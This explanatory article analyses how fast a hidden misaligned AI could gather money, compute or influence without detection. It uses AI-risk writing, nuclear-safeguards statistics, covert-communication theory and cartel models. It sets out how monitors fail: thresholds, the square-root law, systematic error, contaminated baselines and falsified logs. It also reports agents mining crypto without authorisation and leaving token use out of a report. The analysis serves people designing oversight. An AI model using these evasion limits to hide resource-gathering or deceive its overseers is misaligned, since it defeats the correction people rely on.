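# The speed–stealth tradeoff in covert accumulation of resources by a misaligned AI

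## Why a hidden AI would care how fast it gains resources

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. One worry is covert accumulation, in which the AI gathers money, computing power ("compute"), access or influence while hiding this from those who could stop it. The speed–stealth tradeoff is the idea that an AI cannot gather resources quickly and stay well hidden. The higher its rate of acquisition, the more its takings stand out from ordinary activity.

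That idea contains two claims: that faster acquisition raises the chance of detection, and that an agent which hardly minds waiting can go slowly enough to escape detection. Evidence for the first does little to support the second, and one can accept either without the other. For example, a thief who steals slowly may be harder to catch on any given day but still get caught eventually, because the thefts continue for many more days.

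### Where unintended goals come from

Misaligned behaviour comes from a problem with an AI's objectives, not from incompetence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of an AI that its designer wants to make money on the stock market. If the AI picks a share that falls, it has failed at what the designer wanted, but it was still trying to do it. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. Misaligned behaviour can be harder to detect, since everyone in the room notices a bad presentation but may not notice a theft.

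An AI could come to have such goals because developers shape modern systems by training them on their outward behaviour. Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* that this is a very imprecise way to specify a goal, because many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. They conclude that AIs able to carry out large scientific projects will have unintended goals by default. Carlsmith is less sure where the argument leads. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. The speed–stealth tradeoff does not depend on who is right, because it concerns what a misaligned AI could get away with if somebody builds one.

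### Why so many goals call for money and compute

The standard argument comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in existence is one such goal. Acquiring resources is another, because even the sand-counting system could count faster with more money and machines.

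Carlsmith similarly argues that an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one among them, whatever it counts as good. Money, energy, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence all give an agent more options. Compute is especially useful because an AI could use it to run more copies of itself, run them faster, or train new systems. He also points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned strategies that depended on controlling the objects. This evidence is only suggestive, because the trainers did not try to discourage the AIs from acquiring resources, whereas a developer of a commercial system presumably would.

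Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* challenges the convergence thesis by using decision theory to test what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. It does not find that such an agent would be more likely than not to acquire resources, though it does find some built-in biases, including one towards preserving the agent's own desires and one towards choices that leave less to chance. Randomly selected desires may be a poor guide to systems that companies train to carry out long projects, where a bigger budget nearly always helps. Carlsmith himself treats convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. He imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that wrongly favours one town over another but never considers any plan for gaining power, perhaps because training has steered it away from such plans.

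How much power an agent seeks depends on how difficult and risky it is to get. Carlsmith addresses the objection that we shouldn't expect an AI to be greedy, since most people do not devote their lives to becoming billionaires. He replies that most people would still cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Monitors can raise the risk of seeking power by making an AI more likely to be caught.

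### Why the gathering would be hidden

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover in four phases, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes for a reading group. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and grows far more capable. Next, it prepares covertly by forming a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if need be, escaping from human control. Finally, it carries out the plan openly. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on the same chapter, explains that the AI pretends because programmers who knew its intentions might shut it down. It no longer needs to hide once it is strong enough to prevent that.

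Carlsmith argues that, even without a sudden leap in ability, an AI with long-term objectives has a reason to behave well during testing, because good behaviour gets it deployed and deployment gives it more influence. That reason can persist after deployment, for as long as "overt power-seeking is not yet worth the risks of detection and correction". By correction he means that people notice the behaviour and prevent the AI from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. In his examples, correction is easy when a laboratory sees an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and much harder when an AI has already copied itself to an unknown number of computers around the world.

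Carlsmith lists routes by which an AI might gain power, including hacking, money, compute, human labour and social influence, and stresses how many obstacles they involve. The list also includes secrecy, which the other routes depend on. Governments, companies, banks and computing clusters all watch for misuse, and some projects, such as a semiconductor factory costing billions of dollars, are hard to hide at any speed. So it matters, Carlsmith writes, how well a system can hide, for how long and from whom. How much the system takes per month while hiding affects all three.

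The length of the hidden period also depends on how much the AI needs before it can stop hiding. In the usual story, it needs what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, asks whether an AI would have to wait for that before acting against human interests. If it could act with less, it would have less to gather and fewer months in which to get caught. Sotala also describes an AI that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. That AI has gained a good deal of influence without anything going missing from the company's accounts. Such influence is much harder to measure than money or compute, and the statistics of detection apply to it only loosely.

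A misaligned AI could stay hidden for decades, according to IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. Roman Yampolskiy and Alexey Turchin have both written about AIs that wait.

### What a monitor can and cannot see

Suppose a café owner compares the cash in the till with the day's receipts every evening. The two rarely match exactly, because staff sometimes give the wrong change. In a year without theft, the differences average zero, and their typical size (the standard deviation) is £5. This normal level and variation is the baseline, and a loss must stand out against it to be noticed. The anomaly threshold is the deviation at which a monitor raises an alarm. Here, the owner investigates whenever the till is more than £15 short.

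If the owner set the threshold at zero and investigated every shortfall, they would open some 180 investigations a year when no money had been stolen, because an honest till comes up short on about half of all evenings. The false-alarm rate, which is how often a monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, would be 50%. The alarms would also carry almost no information. An employee who took £2 every evening would raise the share of short evenings from 50% to about 66%, so no single alarm could show the owner whether money had been stolen. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of £10 reduces the false alarms to about eight a year, and a threshold of £15 reduces them to about one every two years.

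The same arithmetic applies to anyone who monitors an AI. A developer that screened a million actions a day with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would have to review a thousand false alarms daily. Any workable threshold for raising an alarm is therefore above zero, and activity below it usually goes unnoticed.

The detection hazard is the chance that the dishonest employee is discovered in the next period, given no discovery so far. If the threshold is £15 and an investigation always finds a thief when there is one, an employee who takes £20 a night faces a hazard of about 84% a night. The hazard is 16% at £10 a night and just under 0.5% at £2. So in this simple setting, stealing faster sharply raises the chance of detection. Cutting the theft fivefold, from £10 to £2, cuts the nightly hazard more than thirtyfold.

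Whether the employee will accept so little depends on their discount rate, which is how much less someone values a gain for each period they have to wait. Someone who needs rent money by Friday has a high discount rate. At 5% a month, £1 that arrives in five years is worth less than 5p today; at 0.1% a month, it is worth 94p. The argument from patience assumes that a misaligned AI's discount rate could be closer to 0.1% a month, or even lower.

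### Fewer risks per month, more months

A low hazard does not mean safety, because it applies again in every period. If the hazard is a constant h per month, the chance of remaining undiscovered after n months is

(1 − h)ⁿ

If a hidden AI has a 2% chance of being discovered each month, its chance of staying hidden for five years is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. It is more likely than not to be discovered before the end of the third year.

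Suppose that an AI needs those 60 months to gather what it wants, and that it decides to halve its rate of acquisition. It now needs 120 months. Everything turns on how far the hazard falls in return:

| Hazard per month after halving the rate | Chance of being undiscovered after 120 months |
|---|---|
| 1.5% (falls by a quarter) | 16% |
| 1% (falls by half) | 30% |
| 0.5% (falls by three quarters) | 55% |

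In the middle row the AI has gained nothing by its patience except a later date. Slowing down helps only if the hazard falls by a larger proportion than the rate does. Put generally, an agent that needs a total G and takes r per month must survive G/r months, and when the hazard is small its chance of doing so is roughly

exp(−G × h(r) / r)

where h(r) is the hazard at rate r. The quantity to watch is therefore h(r)/r, the hazard per unit taken. A monitor that wants to defeat a patient adversary has to stop this ratio from falling as the adversary slows down.

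The café shows how the ratio can behave. Let the employee aim for £1,000 in total:

| Taken per night | Hazard per night | Nights needed | Chance of reaching £1,000 undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 16% | 100 | about 3 in 100 million |
| £2 | 0.47% | 500 | 10% |
| £1 | 0.26% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50p | 0.19% | 2,000 | 2% |

Cutting the theft from £10 to £2 greatly reduces the employee's overall risk of being caught, but cutting it further raises that risk again because the hazard has a floor. Even if the employee takes almost nothing, honest miscounting will trigger an investigation about once every two years, and that investigation could uncover the theft. Any source of discovery that doesn't depend on the rate has the same effect, such as a routine audit, a colleague's tip or bad luck. As r approaches zero, this hazard stays constant while the number of months grows without limit.

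These figures understate the thief's risk because they assume the owner judges each evening separately and never adds up the losses. Over 500 evenings, a theft of £2 a night comes to £1,000, while honest errors largely cancel out and would typically leave a difference of only about £110. An owner who kept a running total would notice the loss long before the end. The formula also assumes a constant hazard, but the real hazard can change. It may fall as people come to trust a system that has never caused trouble, or rise as the hoard grows and detection tools improve. The chance of survival is then the product of each month's separate chance, and the best rate of acquisition may change over time.

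### Why the evidence comes mostly from people

As of early October 2026, there is no documented case of an AI secretly accumulating resources over a long period. The closest incidents were brief. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes an agent whose unauthorised cryptocurrency mining set off a cloud firewall. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that in June 2026 an agent used another account's worthless test tokens once and left this out of its final report. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*, OpenAI discovered the incident three months later while reviewing the activity of older models.

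The absence of longer AI cases is weak evidence that none exist, since a successful one would not appear in the public record. People have long taken things slowly and secretly, and courts, auditors and inspectors have recorded how much they took and over how many years. But these records include only the thieves, cartels and spies who were caught, so the averages leave out those who never were.

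## Small losses from a measured stock: nuclear accounting and the square-root law

Statistics can fill part of the gap that court records leave, because the smallest loss that a set of measurements can reveal depends on the measurements and not on past convictions. Nuclear accounting has some of the most thoroughly developed statistics of this kind. Plants that process plutonium or enriched uranium have to show that none is missing. They cannot count the material, so they weigh it, sample it and measure its radiation, and every measurement has a small error.

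### The material balance

Accountants at a nuclear plant draw up a material balance for one area of the plant over one period. Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980), in *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*, an article from the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States, give the equation:

balance = initial inventory + transfers in − transfers out − final inventory

With perfect measurements and no theft, the balance would be zero. In practice it almost never is, and the industry calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". A positive remainder may be due to theft or to slightly inaccurate scales. To judge it, accountants need the remainder's standard deviation when nothing is stolen, which they estimate by combining the errors of all the measurements that go into the balance.

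*An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, explains how large a loss must be for a plant to detect it reliably. If honest balances follow a bell curve and the plant tests only for losses, an alarm threshold of 1.65 standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. A loss equal to the threshold would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be twice the threshold, or 3.3 standard deviations.

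The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kg for plutonium. Detecting a loss of that size with 95% probability requires a balance with a standard deviation of at most about 2.4 kg. Burr and colleagues point out that plants with a large throughput typically can't achieve this over a whole year. The combined measurement error grows with the amount of material processed.

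By 1980, safeguards specialists distinguished abrupt diversion, a single theft of a relatively large amount, from protracted diversion, a series of thefts each too small to show up in a single balance. Smith and colleagues considered protracted diversion harder to detect, and proposed drawing up balances far more often, while the plant keeps running. A balance every eight-hour shift gives 84 balances in four weeks. They argued that this would force a thief to take amounts small enough to disappear in the measurement error of a single shift. The thief would then have to steal many times to get a significant quantity, each time risking discovery by the accounts, the surveillance instruments and the guards.

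### Adding up the losses

Suppose that a thief takes an amount d in every period, and that the balance for each period has an independent error with standard deviation s. In a test of one period, the loss stands out from the noise by a ratio of

d / s

After n periods the thief has taken nd. The errors have added up too, but more slowly, because some are positive and some negative and they partly cancel. For independent errors the variances add, so the sum has a variance of ns² and a standard deviation of s√n. In a cumulative test, which adds up the deviations over all n periods, the loss therefore stands out by

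nd / (s√n) = d√n / s

If the loss each month is a fifth of one month's noise (d/s = 0.2), the total loss equals the accumulated noise after 25 months and is twice the accumulated noise after 100.

To turn this ratio into a date of discovery, take a stock whose monthly balance has an error of s = 10 units. A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, and a 90% chance of detection puts the loss another 1.282 standard deviations above the threshold. The ratio d√n/s must then reach about 2.93, which takes n = (2.93 × 10/d)² months:

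| Loss per month | Months until a 90% chance of detection | Total taken by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | about 2 | 43 units |
| 5 units | about 34 | 171 units |
| 2 units | about 214 | 428 units |

The thief who takes 2 units a month ends up with ten times as much as the thief who takes 20, but needs a hundred times as long, or nearly 18 years. To double the total, a thief must halve the rate and keep stealing for four times as long.

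The same formula gives the most a thief can take at a fixed chance of detection. If c is the ratio that the thief will tolerate, the limit over n periods is cs√n, which grows only with the square root of time, so the permitted rate, cs/√n, falls as n increases. At the 90% level used above, the limit is about 203 units over four years and 405 over sixteen. A thief who plans for sixteen years instead of four can take only 2.1 units a month instead of 4.2, from the first month onwards.

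These limits also apply to an agent that wants only a fixed amount G. If it takes G evenly over n periods, the total stands out by G/(s√n), which shrinks as n grows. So a cumulative test alone does not remove the advantage of going slowly. The hazard per unit taken, h(r)/r, determines whether slowing down helps the agent, and it still falls as the agent slows down.

The café employee would have to spread the theft of £1,000 over about 40 years to have an even chance of passing a 5% cumulative test. Reducing the chance of detection to 10%, only twice the rate at which an honest till would fail the same test, would take more than 800 years. Honest miscounting would continue to set off investigations throughout that time.

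### Testing as the balances come in

A cumulative test at a date fixed in advance has two drawbacks. The loss may be obvious long before that date, and a monitor who tests early and often will raise too many false alarms. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with ten simulated balances in which a thief removed 25 g each time, or 250 g in total. The balances were 47, 2, −109, 76, 2, 40, 62, −20, 34 and 18 g, and few people would spot a steady theft by looking at them. Their sum is 152 g, with a standard deviation of 100 g. This is below the 165 g threshold set by a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the test missed the theft, although it had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size. Repeating the test after each new balance would have given it more chances to detect the theft, but would also have increased the overall risk of a false alarm.

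Their alternative is the sequential probability ratio test, which has two thresholds. The monitor concludes that someone has taken material if the running total rises above the upper threshold, and that nobody has if it drops below the lower one. In between, the monitor waits for another balance. Both thresholds slope upwards, because a steady theft would add to the total each time. On the same simulated data, the running total was still between the thresholds after ten balances and crossed the upper one at the twelfth, when it was 271 g and the true loss was 300 g.

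Not having to wait for a fixed date makes detection considerably faster on average. With the stock from the table above and the same error rates, the standard formula for such a test gives an average of about 19 months to find a loss of 5 units a month, compared with 34 for the fixed test. For a loss of 2 units a month, it gives about 119 months instead of 214. Both times are shorter by the same proportion, so the average detection time still grows as 1/d².

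A sequential test of this kind assumes that the theft, if there is one, began with the first balance. In reality the monitor doesn't know when a theft might start, and years of honest balances could dilute the evidence. Page's test, also known as the cusum test (from "cumulative sum"), deals with this by restarting itself. In the notation of Burr and colleagues, the monitor updates a score after each balance x:

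new score = max(0, old score + x/σ − k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the balance, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts each period. In honest operation the allowance pulls the score back towards zero. The score can't go below zero, so a long honest history can't offset later thefts. A steady loss larger than the allowance makes the score climb until it crosses a threshold h and raises the alarm. The best allowance for detecting a loss of L standard deviations per period is L/2.

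The delay of a cusum test grows roughly as 1/d² as the loss d shrinks. If the loss halves and the monitor halves the allowance to match, the score climbs half as fast. The smaller allowance also lets honest noise push the score higher, so the monitor has to raise the alarm threshold h to keep false alarms rare. If h doubles, the delay quadruples. In practice, a monitor who fixes the number of false alarms per century can raise h by somewhat less, and the delay then grows more slowly than 1/d².

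Nobody can tune one cusum test to every rate of theft. Suppose the monitor of the same stock sets up one test for losses of 10 units a month and another for losses of 2 units a month, each strict enough to give one false alarm in about 78 years. A standard approximation gives these average delays:

| Test | Loss of 10 units a month | Loss of 2 units a month |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to fast loss (k = 0.5, h = 5) | 10 months | about 200 months |
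| Tuned to slow loss (k = 0.1, h = 14.5) | 17 months | about 109 months |

The difference is larger still for abrupt diversion. A single theft of 60 units would push the fast test's score over its threshold more often than not, but would add only about 6 to the slow test's score, which has a threshold of 14.5. Burr and colleagues therefore suggest running two of Page's tests side by side, one with a large allowance and a low threshold and the other with a small allowance and a high threshold. Running both can produce up to twice as many false alarms.

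The same two kinds of test are useful outside nuclear accounting. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), a team led from the US Food and Drug Administration monitored the images going into a medical AI system. They found that a threshold of three standard deviations worked well for picking out single unsuitable images, and a cusum test for detecting small, persistent changes. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, their system detected within two days that the share of unsuitable images had risen from 0–1% to 3–5%.

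### Whether more frequent balances help

Frequent balances catch an abrupt theft sooner, but they do not necessarily catch a slow theft better. Avenhaus and Jaech argued in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981) that dividing a year into many short balances need not improve the chance of detecting a loss and can reduce it.

The reason lies in the derivation above. Suppose that the thief takes amounts d₁, d₂, …, dₙ over n months, and that the monitor somehow knows this pattern in advance and designs the best possible test for it. With independent errors, the loss then stands out by

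√(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / s

For a given total D, this ratio is lowest when all the amounts are equal, and it is then D/(s√n). Since s√n is the standard deviation of the balance for the whole year, a single balance at the end of the year gives the same ratio. Monthly balances therefore don't make it easier to detect a thief who takes the same amount each month, even when the monitor uses them perfectly.

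Monthly measurements can make a steady loss harder to detect if the monitor tests each month separately. With an error of 10 units a month, the error for a year is about 35 units, and a single yearly test has a 95% chance of detecting a steady loss that adds up to 114 units. If the monitor instead tests each month and raises the monthly threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for the whole year, the chance of detecting the same loss falls to about 44%. Monthly tests are better at detecting an abrupt theft. If 40 units are taken in a single month, the monthly tests have a 92% chance of detecting it, compared with 31% for the yearly test.

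Burr and colleagues accept the objection. They write that frequent accounting is "not a panacea", because a single yearly test is more likely to detect a loss spread over the year. They still recommend frequent accounting because they consider the disadvantage slight and the gain against abrupt theft large. The disadvantage is slight only if the monitor combines the monthly figures in a cusum test instead of judging each month alone. A cusum test tuned to the steady loss of 114 units a year, and allowed one false alarm in about 20 years, would raise the alarm after eight months on average.

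How much those four months matter depends on the monitor's goals. Avenhaus (1984), in *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*, translates the IAEA's aims into a high probability of detection and a short expected time to detection. No single test is best at both. A yearly test maximises the probability of detecting a steady loss within the year, but it can't raise an alarm before December.

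The yearly test also depends on an arbitrary calendar. Burr and colleagues consider a thief who takes half of a significant quantity in one year and half in the next. If the plant's measurements are just good enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the whole quantity in one year, each half has only a 50% chance of setting off that year's alarm. Together, the two yearly tests have about a 75% chance of detecting the theft at least once. A running total over both years would have the same chance, with about half as many false alarms. Either way, splitting the theft lowers the chance of detection from 95% to about 75%, rather than to the 50% that one year's test would give alone.

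*Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) compares a yearly cumulative test with more frequent tests over one-year and two-year periods. The frequent tests include single-period thresholds and joint cusum tests, which run more than one cusum test together. The paper argues that monitors should judge frequent accounting by rules that decide after each balance whether to raise an alarm or continue, rather than by rules that wait for the end of a fixed period. This makes the comparison fairer if thefts can start in any month. It also suits AI monitoring, which has no natural end date for an accounting period.

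Real balances are also correlated, because one month's final inventory is the next month's initial inventory. If the accountants overstate it, the first balance comes out too low and the second too high by the same amount. These errors cancel in a running total, where only the first and last inventories matter. To use the correlation when testing single balances, accountants subtract from each balance whatever they could have predicted from the earlier ones. The remaining errors are independent and tend to shrink as the record grows, which makes a theft late in the sequence easier to detect.

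This correction requires the accountants to know how the errors are related. Burr and Hamada (2014), in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, applied a joint cusum test to corrected balances and compared it with methods that learn the pattern from the balances alone. The correction gave better results when the accountants knew exactly how the errors were related. When they had to estimate this and made modest mistakes, the method still worked well on average across a large number of idealised plants, though not necessarily at any particular plant.

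### Hiding a message in noise

Engineers who study covert radio found the same square-root law in a different problem. In their standard set-up, Alice wants to send a message to Bob without the warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Encryption would hide the content of her message but not the transmission, which she can hide only in the background noise of Willie's receiver.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved how much she can send. If α is the probability that Willie raises a false alarm when Alice is silent and β is the probability that he misses her when she transmits, a warden who ignores his receiver and accuses her at random has α + β = 1. Alice wants to keep Willie almost as ignorant as that, with

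α + β ≥ 1 − ε

for some small ε. The theorem, known as the square-root law, is that she can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel. If she tries to send more than that order, then as n grows either Willie detects her almost certainly or Bob can't reliably decode the message. With a hundred times as many uses of the channel she can send only ten times as much, so the average rate of hidden communication falls towards zero.

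The proof depends on how quickly Willie gathers evidence. When Alice transmits with a small power P against noise of power σ², each use of the channel gives him evidence proportional to P²/σ⁴, so halving her power cuts his evidence per use to a quarter. Over n uses, his total evidence is proportional to nP², so she has to reduce P in proportion to 1/√n to keep the total constant. At low power, the number of bits she can send is proportional to nP, and therefore to √n. A steady theft follows the same rule because the evidence in each balance is proportional to d²/s².

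The theorem assumes that the noise at both receivers follows a bell curve with constant power, and that Alice and Bob share a sufficiently long secret, a codebook that Willie has never seen. Willie may know everything else, including how they constructed the codebook and exactly how noisy his own receiver is. Alice needs to know a minimum level for Willie's noise. If she doesn't, she has to send somewhat less than order √n.

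Unlike Alice, who fails if Bob can't decode her message, a thief gains whatever he takes. So only the half of the theorem about detection applies to theft, and the simple derivation above already establishes it for independent errors. The theorem adds that √n remains the boundary even when Willie uses the best possible test.

Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (July 2026) consider a stronger warden in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*. Alice hides her message beneath ordinary public transmissions. Willie knows the protocols, the timing and the calibration data, and he subtracts his best estimate of the public traffic before looking for anything odd. What remains is his receiver noise plus whatever he failed to subtract. They show that the amount Alice can hide still grows as √n, with a constant proportional to the variance of this remainder. If Willie's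 subtraction errors have the same variance as his receiver noise, Alice can hide twice as much as she could if he subtracted perfectly.

Better knowledge of ordinary activity thus lowers the limit without changing its shape, and more accurate measurement of a stock does the same. If the plant halves its monthly error from 10 units to 5, it detects a loss of 5 units a month in about nine months instead of 34, and a loss of 2 units a month in about 54 months instead of 214. Halving the error cuts the detection time to a quarter, and the thief must halve the rate of theft to restore the old delay.

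Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that, when the noise is constant, Alice can transmit the most power for a given amount of evidence by spreading that power evenly. Likewise, an even loss is the hardest to detect in monthly balances. When the noise varies, the hidden signal can be larger in noisier periods, so a monitor gains most by improving measurements in those periods.

### When nobody knows the baseline exactly

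All these limits depend on the monitor knowing what honest operation looks like. Averaging over time reduces random errors but does not correct a mistake about that baseline. If a scale always reads slightly high, the average of a thousand weighings will also be too high.

Suppose that, besides its random error of s each month, the balance has a systematic error that is the same every month. The monitor doesn't know its value, only that its typical size is b. After n months it has contributed an error of about nb, which grows as fast as the theft does. The cumulative loss stands out by

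d / √(s²/n + b²)

The first term under the root shrinks as the months pass, but the second stays. However long the monitor waits, the ratio can't exceed d/b. In the stock with a random error of 10 units a month, a systematic error of only 1 unit a month has this effect:

| Loss per month | 90% detection with random error only | 90% detection with a systematic error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | about 2 months (43 units taken) | about 2 months (44 units taken) |
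| 5 units | about 34 months (171 units) | about 52 months (260 units) |
| 2 units | about 214 months (428 units) | never (the chance levels off at 64%) |

The systematic error is a tenth of the random error and would hardly matter in a single month, but it lets a thief take 2 units a month indefinitely with at least a one-in-three chance of passing any single cumulative test. The total that can stay hidden therefore grows in proportion to time rather than its square root.

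If a monitor overlooked the systematic error and kept the old thresholds, the false-alarm rate of the cumulative test would be 12% after 100 months and 23% after 400, instead of the intended 5%. Smith and colleagues warned in 1980 that measurements relying on the same instrument calibration share its error, and that leaving this out can lead to a gross underestimate of the uncertainty in the running total.

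Covert radio has the same exception. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reviews results in which Alice can send a number of bits proportional to n, which is a constant rate. This can happen when another transmitter jams the channel with randomly varying power, because Willie then doesn't know how strong the noise should be and can't tell Alice's signal from a small rise in noise. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by requiring Willie to know the variance of what remains after his subtraction. They write that if uncertainty about that variance persists, growth in proportion to n may replace the square root. Insider traders have similar cover, because nobody knows exactly how much a share price would have moved without them.

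In practice, baselines are rarely known as well as textbook calculations assume. Burr and colleagues describe how IAEA inspectors remeasure a sample of a plant's declared items and compare their figures with the plant's. The inspectors set their alarm threshold from the differences found at earlier inspections, which may be few. If there were three earlier inspections with ten pairs of measurements each, and the error that changes between inspections is as large as the random error within them, the usual threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations has only a 38% chance of keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% or less. To be 99% sure of keeping it there, the inspectors need a threshold of 2.94. If the error between inspections is four times the error within them, they need 4.23, and each increase in the threshold allows larger losses to go undetected.

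Estimates of the error can also be too low. Specialists can predict an instrument's error by adding up every source of error they know about, or observe it by comparing measurements of the same items. For one gamma-ray method of measuring uranium, predictions of the random error ranged from under 0.5% to about 1%, while comparisons of measurements on drums of uranium oxide gave 2–4%. Safeguards statisticians call the unexplained part of the observed error "dark uncertainty".

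A plant can reduce the effect of systematic error by recalibrating its instruments regularly. If it recalibrates every year, and each calibration has an independent error of the same typical size, the yearly errors begin to cancel as the monthly ones do, and the square-root limit applies again. In the example above, a loss of 2 units a month would again be detectable with 90% probability after about 240 months, which is not much longer than with no systematic error.

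More data on normal operation also helps. Burr and Hamada (2020), in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, use a training period before testing begins to improve their estimate of how the errors of successive balances vary together. But if a theft is already under way at a steady rate and the monitor takes the average of that period as normal, the theft becomes part of the baseline, and later tests can detect only changes from that baseline. The same could happen to a company that learned what its AI system normally does by watching a system that was already misaligned. Ordinary AI activity is also growing quickly, so a baseline soon goes out of date.

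A plant's own security staff generally assume that the accounting records have not been falsified, but international inspectors have to allow for a state that diverts material and alters the records to match, so they remeasure items themselves. They look at each difference between the declared and measured values. They also add up the differences and scale the sum to the whole stock, because many small falsifications can matter as much as one large one. An AI with access to the logs of its own activity would call for the same precaution.

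Even a perfect material balance covers only recorded material. In the early 1990s inspectors learned of a nuclear facility that a state had never declared. They would not have found it by tracking the running totals at declared plants, however long they continued. The IAEA afterwards widened its monitoring from declared plants to whole countries.

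## Cartels that raise prices slowly

The thief in the nuclear examples took the same amount every month. An offender who weighs the proceeds against the risk might instead start fast and slow down, or start slowly and speed up. Economists have analyzed this choice for cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree to charge more than they could under competition. A cartel's customers see the price they pay, but not the price they would have paid without the agreement. The difference between the two is the overcharge, which determines how fast the cartel acquires money.

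### The choice in each period

*Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) models a cartel that chooses how fast to raise its price. Several identical firms agree on a price P in each period, and each earns a profit π(P). Profit rises with price up to the monopoly price, above which lost sales outweigh the gain from charging more. If the firms competed, they would charge a lower price P̂ and each earn π̂.

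The chance that someone discovers the cartel in period t is φ(Pₜ, Pₜ₋₁). It is the detection hazard of earlier sections, and it can depend on this period's price and on last period's. Discovery ends the cartel for good, and each firm then has to pay a fixed fine F and damages X. The damages build up and decay:

Xₜ = βXₜ₋₁ + γx(Pₜ)

Here x(Pₜ) is the harm a firm does in one period, which American courts calculate as the overcharge times the quantity sold. The firm expects to pay γ times that harm. US law sets this multiplier at three, but firms that settle out of court often pay less. Only a fraction β of old damages still counts a period later, because past overcharges become harder to document. If β is 0.95 and the firm does the same harm in every period, its liability reaches about 8γ times the harm of one period after ten periods and levels off at 20γ times.

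The last part is the discount factor δ, the value today of £1 that arrives next period. A patient cartel has a δ close to one, which is the same as a low discount rate. In each period, the firms choose the price that maximises

π(Pₜ) + δφ × (π̂/(1 − δ) − Xₜ − F) + δ(1 − φ) × V(Pₜ, Xₜ)

The first term is this period's profit. The second covers discovery, after which the firms earn only competitive profits and pay the penalties. The third covers the case where nobody discovers them, and V is the value of continuing with the current price and damages. A higher price brings in more now but increases what the firms would pay if caught. Customers also compare the next price with it.

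### Detection by level and detection by change

Harrington first assumed that the chance of discovery depends only on the price level. A slow rise then has no advantage, because customers are as suspicious of a high price reached gradually as of one reached at once. The cartel does best by jumping to a high price in the first period and lowering it afterwards. A new cartel owes no damages, so it has little to lose. As damages build up, discovery becomes more expensive, and the firms lower the price to make discovery less likely.

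He then made the chance of discovery depend on how much the price changes. In this version, customers expect stable prices and become suspicious of a large change. The cartel now does best by raising the price gradually to a long-run level and keeping it there.

One of Harrington's numerical examples shows how much the cartel gains by going slowly. A constant price carries a 1% chance of discovery per period, from sources such as whistleblowers inside the firms. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price in a single step carries a 90% chance, and the added risk grows with the square of the price change. If the cartel divides the rise into equal steps and then holds the price constant, its chances are:

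| Number of steps | Chance of discovery at each step | Chance of being undiscovered after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% |
| 2 | 23% | 54% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 75% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 83% |

With ten steps, each step adds a hundredth of the risk that a single jump adds, so all ten add about a tenth. The hazard per unit taken therefore falls as the cartel slows down, but only up to a point. With the constant 1% risk, a cartel that only wanted to reach the monopoly price undiscovered would do best with nine or ten steps.

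When Harrington changes the same example so that the chance of discovery depends only on the price level, a cartel charging the monopoly price faces a 10% chance of discovery in every period, however it reached that price. After ten periods at that price, it has a 35% chance of remaining undiscovered.

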